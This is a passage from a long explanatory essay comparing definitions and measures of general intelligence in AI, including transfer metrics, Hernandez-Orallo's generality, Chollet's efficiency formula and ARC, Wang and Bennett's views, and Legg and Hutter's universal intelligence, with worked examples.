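| Score of Y | 10 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 67 | 70 |
| Score of the untrained copy | 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

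### Measuring transfer

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys methods for programs that learn from rewards and describes five common measures of transfer. Total reward and the transfer ratio share a row in the table because both use the area under the learning curve.

| Measure | Result for Y | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-try performance (*jumpstart*) | no benefit | ignores learning on the new task |
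| Practice saved (*time to threshold*) | 10 attempts, for a threshold of 60 | depends on the threshold |
| Final level (*asymptotic performance*) | no benefit | ignores how long learning took |
| Area under the curve | 2,520 against 1,800, or 40% more | depends on when the test stops and how scores are set |

Two of the four rows show no transfer, although Y learned faster than its copy. The practice saved would also have been zero if the threshold had been 70. The 40% advantage would fall to 31% if the examiners added 10 points to every score, even though neither system had done anything differently. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together, and think it may be impossible to rank transfer methods in a single order.

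The table also leaves out Y's earlier training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls this the *weak transfer* setting, as opposed to the *strong transfer* setting, which counts earlier training. If Y made 500 attempts at the familiar tasks, it needed 530 attempts in total to reach 60 on the new ones, while its copy needed 40. If the earlier training saved 10 attempts on every such set of new tasks, it would break even after 50 sets. So the breadth of a system's transfer matters even to someone who only cares about the total number of attempts.

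Taylor and Stone think that treating earlier training time as a sunk cost suits a fully autonomous learner that is reusing what it knows. They prefer to count all the training when a person has designed a series of easier tasks to prepare the learner for a hard one. Most of the methods in their survey relied on this kind of human guidance but ignored the earlier training time.

*Physical AI* extends the bill to human help. Demonstrations, feedback from people and manual adjustments for a new task all count towards its adaptation cost, along with the machine's own experience, time and computation, and the risk it runs while learning. A system can therefore accept help and still be general, as long as it does not need a redesign for every task. (Where ordinary help turns into rebuilding is disputed.)

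There is no natural way to convert between attempts and demonstrations. If one robot reaches 70 after 50 attempts alone and another does so after 5 attempts and 20 demonstrations, the better choice depends on whether broken crockery or the demonstrator's time costs more. The comparison is straightforward only when one robot needs fewer of both.

Taylor and Stone say that none of these measures is suitable for comparisons between domains, which is a harder problem for the definition. Learning a board game in ten fewer attempts is not the same achievement as learning to land a helicopter in ten fewer attempts. The definition covers "many domains", so it needs a way to compare them on a common scale.

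### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) use difficulty as the common scale. They plot ψ(h), the share of problems an agent solves at difficulty h, and define its *capability* as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Capability has the same units as difficulty, and indicates roughly how hard a problem the agent can handle. Generality depends on where the successes lie. If an agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the curve looks like a cliff, and the agent is as general as possible for its capability. Failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones smear out the cliff. The *spread* measures by how much:

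S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. Take three invented agents and problems with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
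| nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

On an exam with equal numbers of problems at each difficulty, all three agents would score 50%, but only the first can be relied on to solve every problem easier than one it has already solved. The method also avoids the need to decide where one domain ends and another begins, because an agent that neglects a whole type of problem will fail some easy ones, which increases its spread.

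The researchers applied this to people, animals and machines. In one test, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in 23 mazes. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of participants had negative scores, which means they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The researchers calculated difficulty using a measure related to description length that also counts a program's running time. The people's mean generality was 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that kind but failed easy series of other kinds.

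In an image-recognition test, humans were more general than macaques and six neural networks of the time. Capability and generality were closely correlated in this test (0.92), possibly because the range of difficulties was narrow. Rats that had to remember up to 72 odours showed little generality, and the number of odours was a poor predictor of whether a rat would answer correctly.

These results bear on Spearman's old hypothesis that the general factor *g* matters less among more able people. Applied to individuals, the hypothesis suggests that more capable agents should be less general. Across all the tests, the researchers found this pattern only once, among programs that classified iris flowers, and only with one of two difficulty measures. Changing the measure also changed which program came out as the most general, so the soundness of generality in this sense depends on how difficulty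 is measured.

Without such a scale, X's low score on new tasks would be hard to interpret. X is a specialist if the new tasks are as easy as the familiar ones, but if they are far harder, X may be quite general and not capable enough to solve them.

The experiments measured skills the agents already had, so they don't directly measure transfer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest extending the method to learning, where a task's difficulty would depend on how much exploration and teaching it requires and which other skills it presupposes. They call this a research programme for years to come. For Y, the extension would mean plotting success after fifty attempts at each new task against how hard the task is to learn.

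### How well people transfer

People are the usual example of general intelligence, but training them in one skill may not make them better at unrelated ones. Chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent than average, and some researchers concluded that chess or music lessons make children cleverer. It could equally be that cleverer children are more likely to excel at chess. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, analysed studies of chess, music and working-memory training, and found that the apparent benefits shrank as the quality of the experiments improved.

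*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), a later and larger analysis, combined existing meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. Far transfer, to abilities such as reasoning and language, was small or absent, and it was zero after correction for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The result held for children, adults and older adults, and for video games, music and chess as well as memory training.

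The original studies looked promising partly because they were small. They typically had 20 participants per group, enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, so the published positive results tend to be exaggerated. Reliably detecting an effect of realistic size would take about 175 people per group, which almost no study had.

*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* similarly estimates very little lasting far transfer in people with mild cognitive impairment, at 0.02 standard deviations across five trials with 397 participants. The estimate is uncertain enough that a modest benefit or harm would also fit the data.

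Some evidence goes against this. Bigand and Tillmann, in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed Sala and Gobet's later data on music and found a significant effect. They argue that the original analysis did not consistently separate near from far transfer. *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging* reports that 74 of 180 older adults improved on an untrained test of fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) after four weeks of practice on a logical reasoning task. However, only 19 of the 74 kept the gain for three months, and transfer from one reasoning task to another is not very far.

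A common explanation for weak far transfer is the theory of common elements, which Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901. It holds that learning carries over to the extent that two domains share features. Learning analytic geometry helps with calculus because the subjects overlap, but learning Latin sentence structure probably doesn't.

None of this shows that people lack general intelligence. A person can still learn French even if chess lessons didn't help her do it. The experiments also compare people who had a few weeks of training with people who went without it, and everyone in both groups already has years of experience. The experiments therefore measure what the training adds, and can't detect whatever both groups have been transferring since childhood.

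The composite definition works better here than a stricter one would, because it requires a system to improve in new domains but doesn't require practice in one domain to improve performance in an unrelated one. That further requirement might exclude most people. However, a system could satisfy the composite definition by learning every domain from scratch. Y's untrained copy also climbs from 10 to 70, so after fifty attempts the two rate equally under the definition. To credit Y with transfer as well, we have to compare how much practice each needed to reach the scores along the way.

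### Familiar relations in unfamiliar problems

If chess lessons transfer so poorly, it is puzzling that people can handle new situations at all. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that the situations are less new than they look. He first argues that general intelligence can't have evolved as an adaptation to novelty, contrary to what the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa and others have proposed. Natural selection can build a complex ability only in response to conditions that recur over many generations, and truly new conditions by definition do not recur.

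Koenigshofer's solution is to divide every problem into details, which may be new, and abstract relations, which are not. The relations he names are causality, similarity and covariation (the tendency of some events to go together). Over many generations the details vary and average out, while the relations stay the same and can shape the brain. On this view, people are born with a rough grasp of how causes work and how to use resemblances, and they apply it to problems whose details their ancestors never met.

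One of Kanazawa's examples of novelty is a fire that starts when lightning strikes a tree near a camp. He says this can't be a recurring problem because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer replies that by this reasoning an apple falling in Yorkshire and an apple falling in London would be unrelated events, and Newton would have had no general law to discover. The campers can use the fire's resemblance to earlier ones to predict where it will spread. If they have seen water or dirt put out a small fire, they can try the same on this one and see whether it works. Similar reasoning applies to Kanazawa's other examples, a drought and a flooded river.

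Koenigshofer even writes that no situation or problem "is ever entirely novel". The claim is plausible, but partly because the three relations are so abstract. Brush fires and quantum mechanics both involve causality, yet people find brush fires much easier to understand. So we can't predict whether anyone will solve a problem just from knowing that it contains familiar relations. The argument is also about where an ability came from, and that origin need not limit what people can now do with the ability.

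His view fits well with weak far transfer. Under the theory of common elements, practising chess helps with mathematics by improving what the two share. If they share mainly causality and similarity, and everyone already has a working grasp of those relations, a few weeks of chess will add little to it. People could then learn in many domains without gaining much in one from practice in another.

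### What the definition can still claim

If Koenigshofer is right, "unfamiliar" in the definition has to mean unfamiliar in its details, because a system that relies on causes and resemblances will fail where there are none. The No Free Lunch theorems set related limits on learning. In *Physical AI*, the Shanghai team accepts such limits from the start. They treat generality as always relative to a stated scope, performance standard and resource budget, and never as extending to every conceivable task.

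The definition supports some firm comparisons within a stated scope. If system Y matches or beats system X in every domain without using more resources, and clearly beats it in at least one, then Y is more general over that scope. If Y learns music faster and X learns law faster, they can't be ranked until someone decides how much each domain matters. Testing more domains makes the result more informative, but it also makes it less likely that one system will match or beat the other in all of them.

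The definition can't be used to decide when AGI has arrived, because "to the degree that" sets no threshold. A contract or law that requires a yes-or-no answer would need a threshold from another source, such as the Shanghai team's comparison to capable humans.

The definition also doesn't account for how a system became adaptable. Suppose two systems both improve their scores from 10 to 70 on the same new tasks in fifty attempts, but one was trained beforehand on a thousand times as much data as the other. The definition rates them equally, though many people would call the one with less training more intelligent.

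## Intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond what it practised. It can therefore distinguish between two systems that adapt equally well if one had more earlier training.

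### How to buy skill

If a person plays chess well, we can safely conclude that she is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have used some broader ability to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because their developers can give them any level of skill in two other ways.

One way to give a system skill without making it more intelligent is to supply priors. An engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ test question and write the method into a program. The program may then get full marks, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Deep Blue's skill at chess came mostly from its engineers in this way.

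The other is to supply data. Imagine a program that stores video-game situations and a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. Its rule for judging similarity never improves, so more data doesn't make it better at coping with situations unlike those it has stored. But if it can store enough examples, it can reach any level of skill at the game.

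Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

The argument is strongest for tasks like video games, where developers can produce as much data as they want, and weaker for tasks like driving. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep-learning model to learn to drive. A system that drove well after seeing only a tiny fraction of possible traffic situations would have to be generalizing to some extent. So skill is some evidence of intelligence, but we need to know how the system got it.

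Chollet accepts that generalization comes in degrees. *Local* generalization means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. *Broad* generalization means coping with unforeseen situations across a whole activity, such as making coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme* generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also wants tests to use situations new to both the system and its developers, because otherwise the developers can solve the problem in advance and the system is credited with their solution.

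### The formula, term by term

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. The learner turns practice into a *skill program*, which is a fixed program for one task. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is (part of) the learner, and the finished network is the skill program. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the learner. His formula for the learner's intelligence is:

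I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The average covers every task in the *scope*, the range of tasks chosen for the comparison. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much we value solving it. Both are subjective. C is a *curriculum*, one complete course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

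The other three terms use *description length*. The description length of a string of digits, ℓ(s), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Similarly, ℓ(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets x for free. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, the three terms are:

- *Priors*: P = [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S | learner at the start)] / ℓ(S). This is the share of the solution that the learner has before it practises.
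- *Experience*: E = Σ [ℓ(S | learner) − ℓ(S | learner and new data)] / ℓ(S), added up over every step of practice. This is the relevant information that each step offers the learner and that it doesn't already have.
- *Generalization difficulty*: GD = ℓ(S | R and learner at the start) / ℓ(S), where R is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in practice. This is the share of the solution that R and the learner's priors leave out. (Chollet's wording has it the other way round, but the formula and the rest of his argument require this reading.)

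A task's generalization difficulty (GD) depends on how much we would have to add to the simplest rule that works in training to make it work in the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label numbers as true or false. In training it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule gets the test wrong, because the test number, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule also works in the test, GD is zero and the task contributes nothing to the score.

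### Four learners and a card game

Suppose the shortest program that plays a card game well is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner and a slow learner both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 and both have 800 bits left to acquire.

The quick learner keeps all the relevant information in every lesson. It receives 800 bits before it plays well, so E is 0.8. The slow learner keeps only half of what each lesson offers and has to see the rest again. It receives 1,600 bits before it plays equally well, so E is 1.6. Suppose that R and the learners' priors together leave out 400 bits, so GD is 0.4. If we set θ, ω and the probability of success to 1, the quick learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.40 and the slow learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.22.

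The table adds two systems that reach the same skill. The prepared learner also wastes nothing, but it starts with 600 of the 1,000 bits, while the finished program starts with all 1,000.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Prepared learner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Finished program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

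The finished program scores zero, which is right if built-in skill is no sign of intelligence. The prepared learner's third place is harder to defend, because it needs half as much experience as the quick learner and a quarter as much as the slow one, and wastes none of it. For any learner that wastes nothing and ends up with the whole solution, P and E add up to 1 however much it knew at the start. Prior knowledge therefore lowers such a learner's score only by lowering GD, and here GD falls enough to put the prepared learner behind the slow one, which wastes some of its experience.

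The formula is therefore a poor guide to which system learns better when the systems have different priors. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, though his reason is that priors are impractical to measure in full. He also requires a shared scope of tasks. If we averaged each system's score only over the tasks it can learn, a system that learned one game very well would score higher than one that learned a thousand games fairly well.

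### The definition of AGI that follows

The formula has no threshold for general intelligence, so Chollet uses human learning as the threshold. An AGI is then a system that can learn any skill a typical person can, as efficiently as people do. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) drop the comparison with people and describe AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems that it was not designed or trained for.

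Like the composite definition based on feedback and transfer, this definition gives no credit for skill at tasks that the builders prepared the system for, and it counts the builders' work as help. Under both definitions, system Y, the fast learner in the earlier example, would rank above system X.

Chollet's definition is stricter about earlier training. If two systems learn new tasks equally fast, the one with more training relevant to those tasks counts as less intelligent. Irrelevant training barely lowers a system's score, however much of it there is.

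His definition also requires a machine to learn as efficiently as people do. A machine that could learn every human profession with ten times the practice people need would do very well under the composite definition, but it would not be an AGI under his. This seems too strict if the machine can practise on a thousand computers at once.

Chollet's formal version of the definition is less demanding in one respect, because it resets the learner's memory before each new task and so can't measure whether learning one task helps with the next. He made this simplification for convenience and says the formula can be extended to lifelong learning.

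### Wang's test: does it still learn?

In 1995, Wang defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He assumes that a system never has enough resources, rather than penalizing it for the resources it uses. Under this assumption, the system is *finite*, so its speed and memory are roughly constant. It works in *real time*, so new tasks arrive while it is busy and a late answer may be worthless. It is also *open*, so the content of what it may be told or asked to do is unrestricted. A receptionist at a busy clinic, for example, works under all three conditions.

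Wang's "insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang's definition excludes systems that stay within their limits by refusing anything too hard. Xu prefers "limited" when defining intelligence, so that ordinary machine learning qualifies, and requires an open environment only for *general* intelligence.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "a constant and invariant ability", which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. A highly skilled system that no longer learns is therefore not intelligent. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, since a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one when conditions hardly change. Neither works when conditions change unpredictably, so intelligence is useful between these extremes, where the world changes slowly enough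 for experience to remain a guide.

He also judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after three wet weeks has adapted, even if a drought follows and she can't sell them. This makes sense for a single decision, since nobody can know the future. But it doesn't exclude a system that keeps adjusting without ever improving. The composite definition does, by requiring better outcomes, and so does Xu, by requiring that performance tend to improve while the environment is fairly stable. Such systems are a good reason to give success more weight, as *Defining Artificial Intelligence* recommends.

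Wang accepts that one system can be more intelligent than another because it takes in more forms of knowledge, reorganises them in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently. He has no unit for any of these, and doubts that a fixed set of problems could measure them. IQ tests can measure learning ability in people because people start with similar innate abilities. Whoever solves more problems has probably learned better, whereas a computer built to pass the test may have learned nothing.

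In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an essay from soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Wang objects that ChatGPT imitates the way people use language, whereas an intelligent system would use language for its own purposes. He also points out that the logic of models at the time was good on some subjects and confused on others, often depending on how much training data they had, although valid reasoning doesn't depend on the subject. He doesn't base his argument on fixed weights, although a language model whose weights no longer change looks like an obvious example of a constant ability.

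A model with fixed weights can still learn from notes or from examples in a conversation. Whether its ability is constant therefore depends on whether we count those notes and examples as part of the system.

### Bennett's artificial scientist

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) builds on Wang's definition and counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an *artificial scientist* would set its own priorities and plan and run experiments. It would have to learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring to gain knowledge against using what it already knows.

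Experiments matter because watching alone often doesn't show what causes an outcome. Suppose a gardener gives more water to the plants in the sunniest bed, and those plants grow best. Someone who only watches can't tell whether the water or the sun is responsible. Giving some plants in the shade the same amount of water would help to separate the two effects. A robot also runs an experiment when it gives a stuck drawer a small push to find out whether it is latched.

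Chollet's formula allows a system to choose what to try, but gives it little credit for choosing well. Suppose two systems must find a number between 1 and 1,024. One halves the range with each question and needs 10 questions. The other asks about one number at a time and needs about 512 on average. Both end up with the same 10 bits of relevant information, so if neither forgets anything, E is the same for both. If each question were a week-long laboratory experiment, the first system would finish in ten weeks and the second in about ten years, so a definition built around a scientist should not rate them equally.

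Bennett's measure of adaptability also includes *sample efficiency*, which is how few examples a system needs to learn something. He argues that besides saving data, sample efficiency matters for handling unusual cases, because we have few examples of them by definition. If two models train on the same data, the more sample-efficient one should therefore handle unusual cases at least as well as the other.

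He says that A is more adaptable than B if A can complete every task that B can, plus others. A task includes the system's body and surroundings as well as its goal, so energy and time matter directly. For example, a robot whose battery runs out halfway through a task has not completed it.

This avoids description lengths, but it can't rank two machines that each do something the other can't. The composite definition has the same problem. Read strictly, "at least as generally as a human scientist" would require a machine to complete every task that the scientist can. A machine that made discoveries in every science but couldn't ride a bicycle would then fail to meet the definition if the scientist could ride one.

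Bennett's deeper objection to Chollet's approach is that we can't tell much about how a system will perform from its software alone. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it and f₃ is the environment that determines whether it succeeds. The same chess program may win on a fast computer and lose on time on a slow one. Bennett calls the mistake of judging software alone *computational dualism*, after Descartes' separation of mind and body.

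He also doubts that the shortest rule is the best to learn. He prefers the "weakest" rule, the one that fits the requirements while restricting behaviour least. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing simple ones. Binary arithmetic is a small, tidy domain, so this is only modest evidence about learning in general. But the result supports Chollet's own point that the simplest rule that fits past situations may not be the best preparation for new ones.

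### Lengths nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly for a real system, because no program can compute description lengths in general. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one whose description length is over a million bits. But this short program would itself be a description of that string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

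Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its description length. But P, E and GD depend on differences and ratios of these lengths, and upper limits on the lengths don't put a limit on their differences or ratios.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes a length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. This hardly matters for a very long program, but our 1,000-bit card game might take only a few bits in a language that has the game as a built-in command. Bennett considers this dependence a serious flaw because people choose the language, and their choice need not reflect anything about the world.

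Chollet calls his formula a useful perspective, not the one true definition. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI), is designed to hold the formula's main quantities steady instead of calculating them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which limits how much test-takers can practise. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols, only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. According to Chollet and colleagues, at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

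Approximate description lengths are still useful for building systems. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, searches for a short description of one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training. It has only 76,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion in the language model GPT-3. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. This supports the idea that finding short descriptions helps with unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the intelligence score.

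### Counting what a system already knew

Even with a perfect way to measure description length, we would have to decide when learning starts. A language model that trained on much of the internet might have picked up 900 of the 1,000 bits needed for the card game. If we start counting after that training, P is 0.9. Only 100 bits are missing, so GD is at most 0.1, and P and E add up to at least 1 if the model acquires those bits. Its score for the game is therefore at most 0.1. If we start counting before the training, the internet becomes part of its experience and the upper limit rises to 1, even though the model's skill is the same.

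The same problem arises with people. A person's learning could be counted from birth, with evolution supplying the priors, or from the moment she sits down to take the test. Chollet based ARC on knowledge he considered innate, but Chollet and colleagues describe the same knowledge as something children acquire early, typically before the age of four. Adults taking the test also have decades of practice at moving objects and noticing patterns, which helps them even when the puzzles contain no words or symbols.

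A further difficulty with language models is knowing what their training data covered. A contributor to a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) points out that the range of a training set is very hard to define when it includes a substantial part of the text on the internet. We also cannot simply ask whether a new problem lies inside or outside that range, because problems can vary in so many ways at once that almost every new input counts as outside.

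Even a complete list of the training data would not be enough to apply the formula, which counts only knowledge that shortens the solution to the task in question. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about symmetry but never on a particular grid puzzle, and it's unclear how many bits those pages take off the puzzle's solution.

Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still have learned a great deal about similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the leading models of late 2025 still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject, and that this had created new forms of contamination in tests. They also credit those models with some real ability to reason about new problems. That ability is hard to measure separately from the models' knowledge, because nobody can remove the knowledge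 before testing them.

A system's prior knowledge is easier to account for when the system has had no earlier training. CompressARC learns from a single puzzle, so its training data are fully known. But Liao and Gu designed its network for grid puzzles, and those design choices are also priors. For a system that has had earlier training, a comparison with a copy that missed part of it, as with system Y, would show what that part contributed, but not how much the system knew in total.

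Chen (2026) examines learning efficiency in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, but prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This definition avoids the need to count priors because it ignores where the ability came from. A model would often predict better, and so seem more intelligent, simply because it was trained on more text.

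### Efficient in what?

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He chose this as the most useful measure for AI research at the time, and mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two systems. These ARC-AGI-2 results come from Chollet and colleagues, and the last column divides the cost per puzzle by the share solved.

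| System (late 2025) | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the competition winner | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |

The software in the last row, from the company Poetiq, makes the model check and revise its answers. The competition used its own private set of puzzles, so the comparison with NVARC is only rough. Still, the more expensive systems solved more puzzles. All three see the same small number of examples in each puzzle, so the most expensive one uses those examples most efficiently, although it is the least cost-efficient. If we count all the data a system has trained on, CompressARC uses data more efficiently than all three, although it solves only 4% of these puzzles.

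Actions and energy can conflict in the same way. Suppose one robot learns to open a latch in 10 attempts, but plans so much between attempts that it uses 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Another needs 200 attempts but uses half a kilowatt-hour. The first is better if each attempt risks breaking the latch, and the second if the robot runs on a small battery.

The standard "as efficiently as a human" is incomplete unless it specifies which resource to measure, because a machine could need fewer examples than a person but far more electricity. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by leaving resources out of their definition, and Wang quotes their view that adding them would be "either superfluous, or wrong".

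## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence purely by results, so they leave resources out. They started with ten definitions by psychologists, such as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and found three ideas in common. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with something outside itself. It involves success, which implies a goal. And since most of the definitions stress learning or adapting, the individual can't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

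### The formula

In the formal version, an *agent* and an *environment* take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good player who keeps seeing two heads will suspect the coins are biased and switch to guessing two.

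Rewards are useful because a general test can't assume that the agent understands instructions. Dog trainers have the same problem and solve it with treats. (The environment fixes what earns a reward, although *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents with other goals.)

The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × V(π, μ)

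- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including games of chance, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- ℓ(μ) is the environment's description length in bits.
- 2^(−ℓ(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of description halves it.

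There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An IQ test would count 58 as wrong. Giving simple environments more weight has a similar effect, because agents that favor simple explanations then do better on average.

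An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. For example, an environment with intricate rules could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### A specialist and a learner

Suppose that only three environments exist. Two are ten-round button games in which the correct button earns 0.1 per round and the other earns nothing. The third is a hard puzzle that earns 1 if solved. One agent, the specialist, can solve the puzzle but always presses the left button in the games. Another agent, the learner, can't solve the puzzle, but in the games it presses left first and switches to the right if it gets nothing.

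| Environment | Description length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right button pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hard puzzle | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist's universal intelligence is 1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.126. The learner's is 1/8 + 0.9/8, or about 0.238. A plain average of the rewards would put the specialist ahead, 0.67 to 0.63. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats it.

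The formula has no term for learning, but nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. The two button games look identical until the first reward. An agent that ignores its rewards has to play both the same way, and every press that gets a reward in one game fails in the other, so its expected rewards in the two games always add up to 1. Only an agent that uses its rewards can get a higher total, and the learner gets 1.9.

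The formula also rules out rebuilding the agent for each environment, because the same agent π is scored in all of them. Transfer between environments doesn't directly raise the score, since the agent starts each one with no history. But a single environment can contain several tasks in a row, such as a thousand games of chess followed by a thousand of draughts. An agent that learns draughts faster because it has played chess will get more reward in that environment.

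Planning raises an agent's score in the same indirect way. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down. Climbing and then sliding takes two rounds and earns over five times as much as resting for both. Much like the dog at the fence, an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from any random moves.

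### How much does slow learning cost?

Chen treats optimizing rewards and learning efficiently as two separate definitions of intelligence. Chollet's formula divides by experience, so slow learning lowers the score even if it does no other harm. In universal intelligence, slow learning lowers the score only through the rewards the agent misses while learning.

Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter allow rewards to be spread over time differently in each environment, as long as the total never exceeds 1. They don't discount later rewards at a fixed rate because that would limit how far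 ahead an agent needs to look, and some tasks require looking further.

The definitions differ most over systems that don't learn. Chollet's formula gives a finished program a score of zero, while universal intelligence gives it credit for whatever it achieves. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table storing the best possible agent's response to every history up to some length can, in principle, come as close as we like to the top score. The table would press left, get nothing and switch to the right, just as the learner does, because someone had already written down what to do after each result.

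Such a table would be far too large to build. The philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, using the example of a similar table that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds.

### AIXI, the best possible agent

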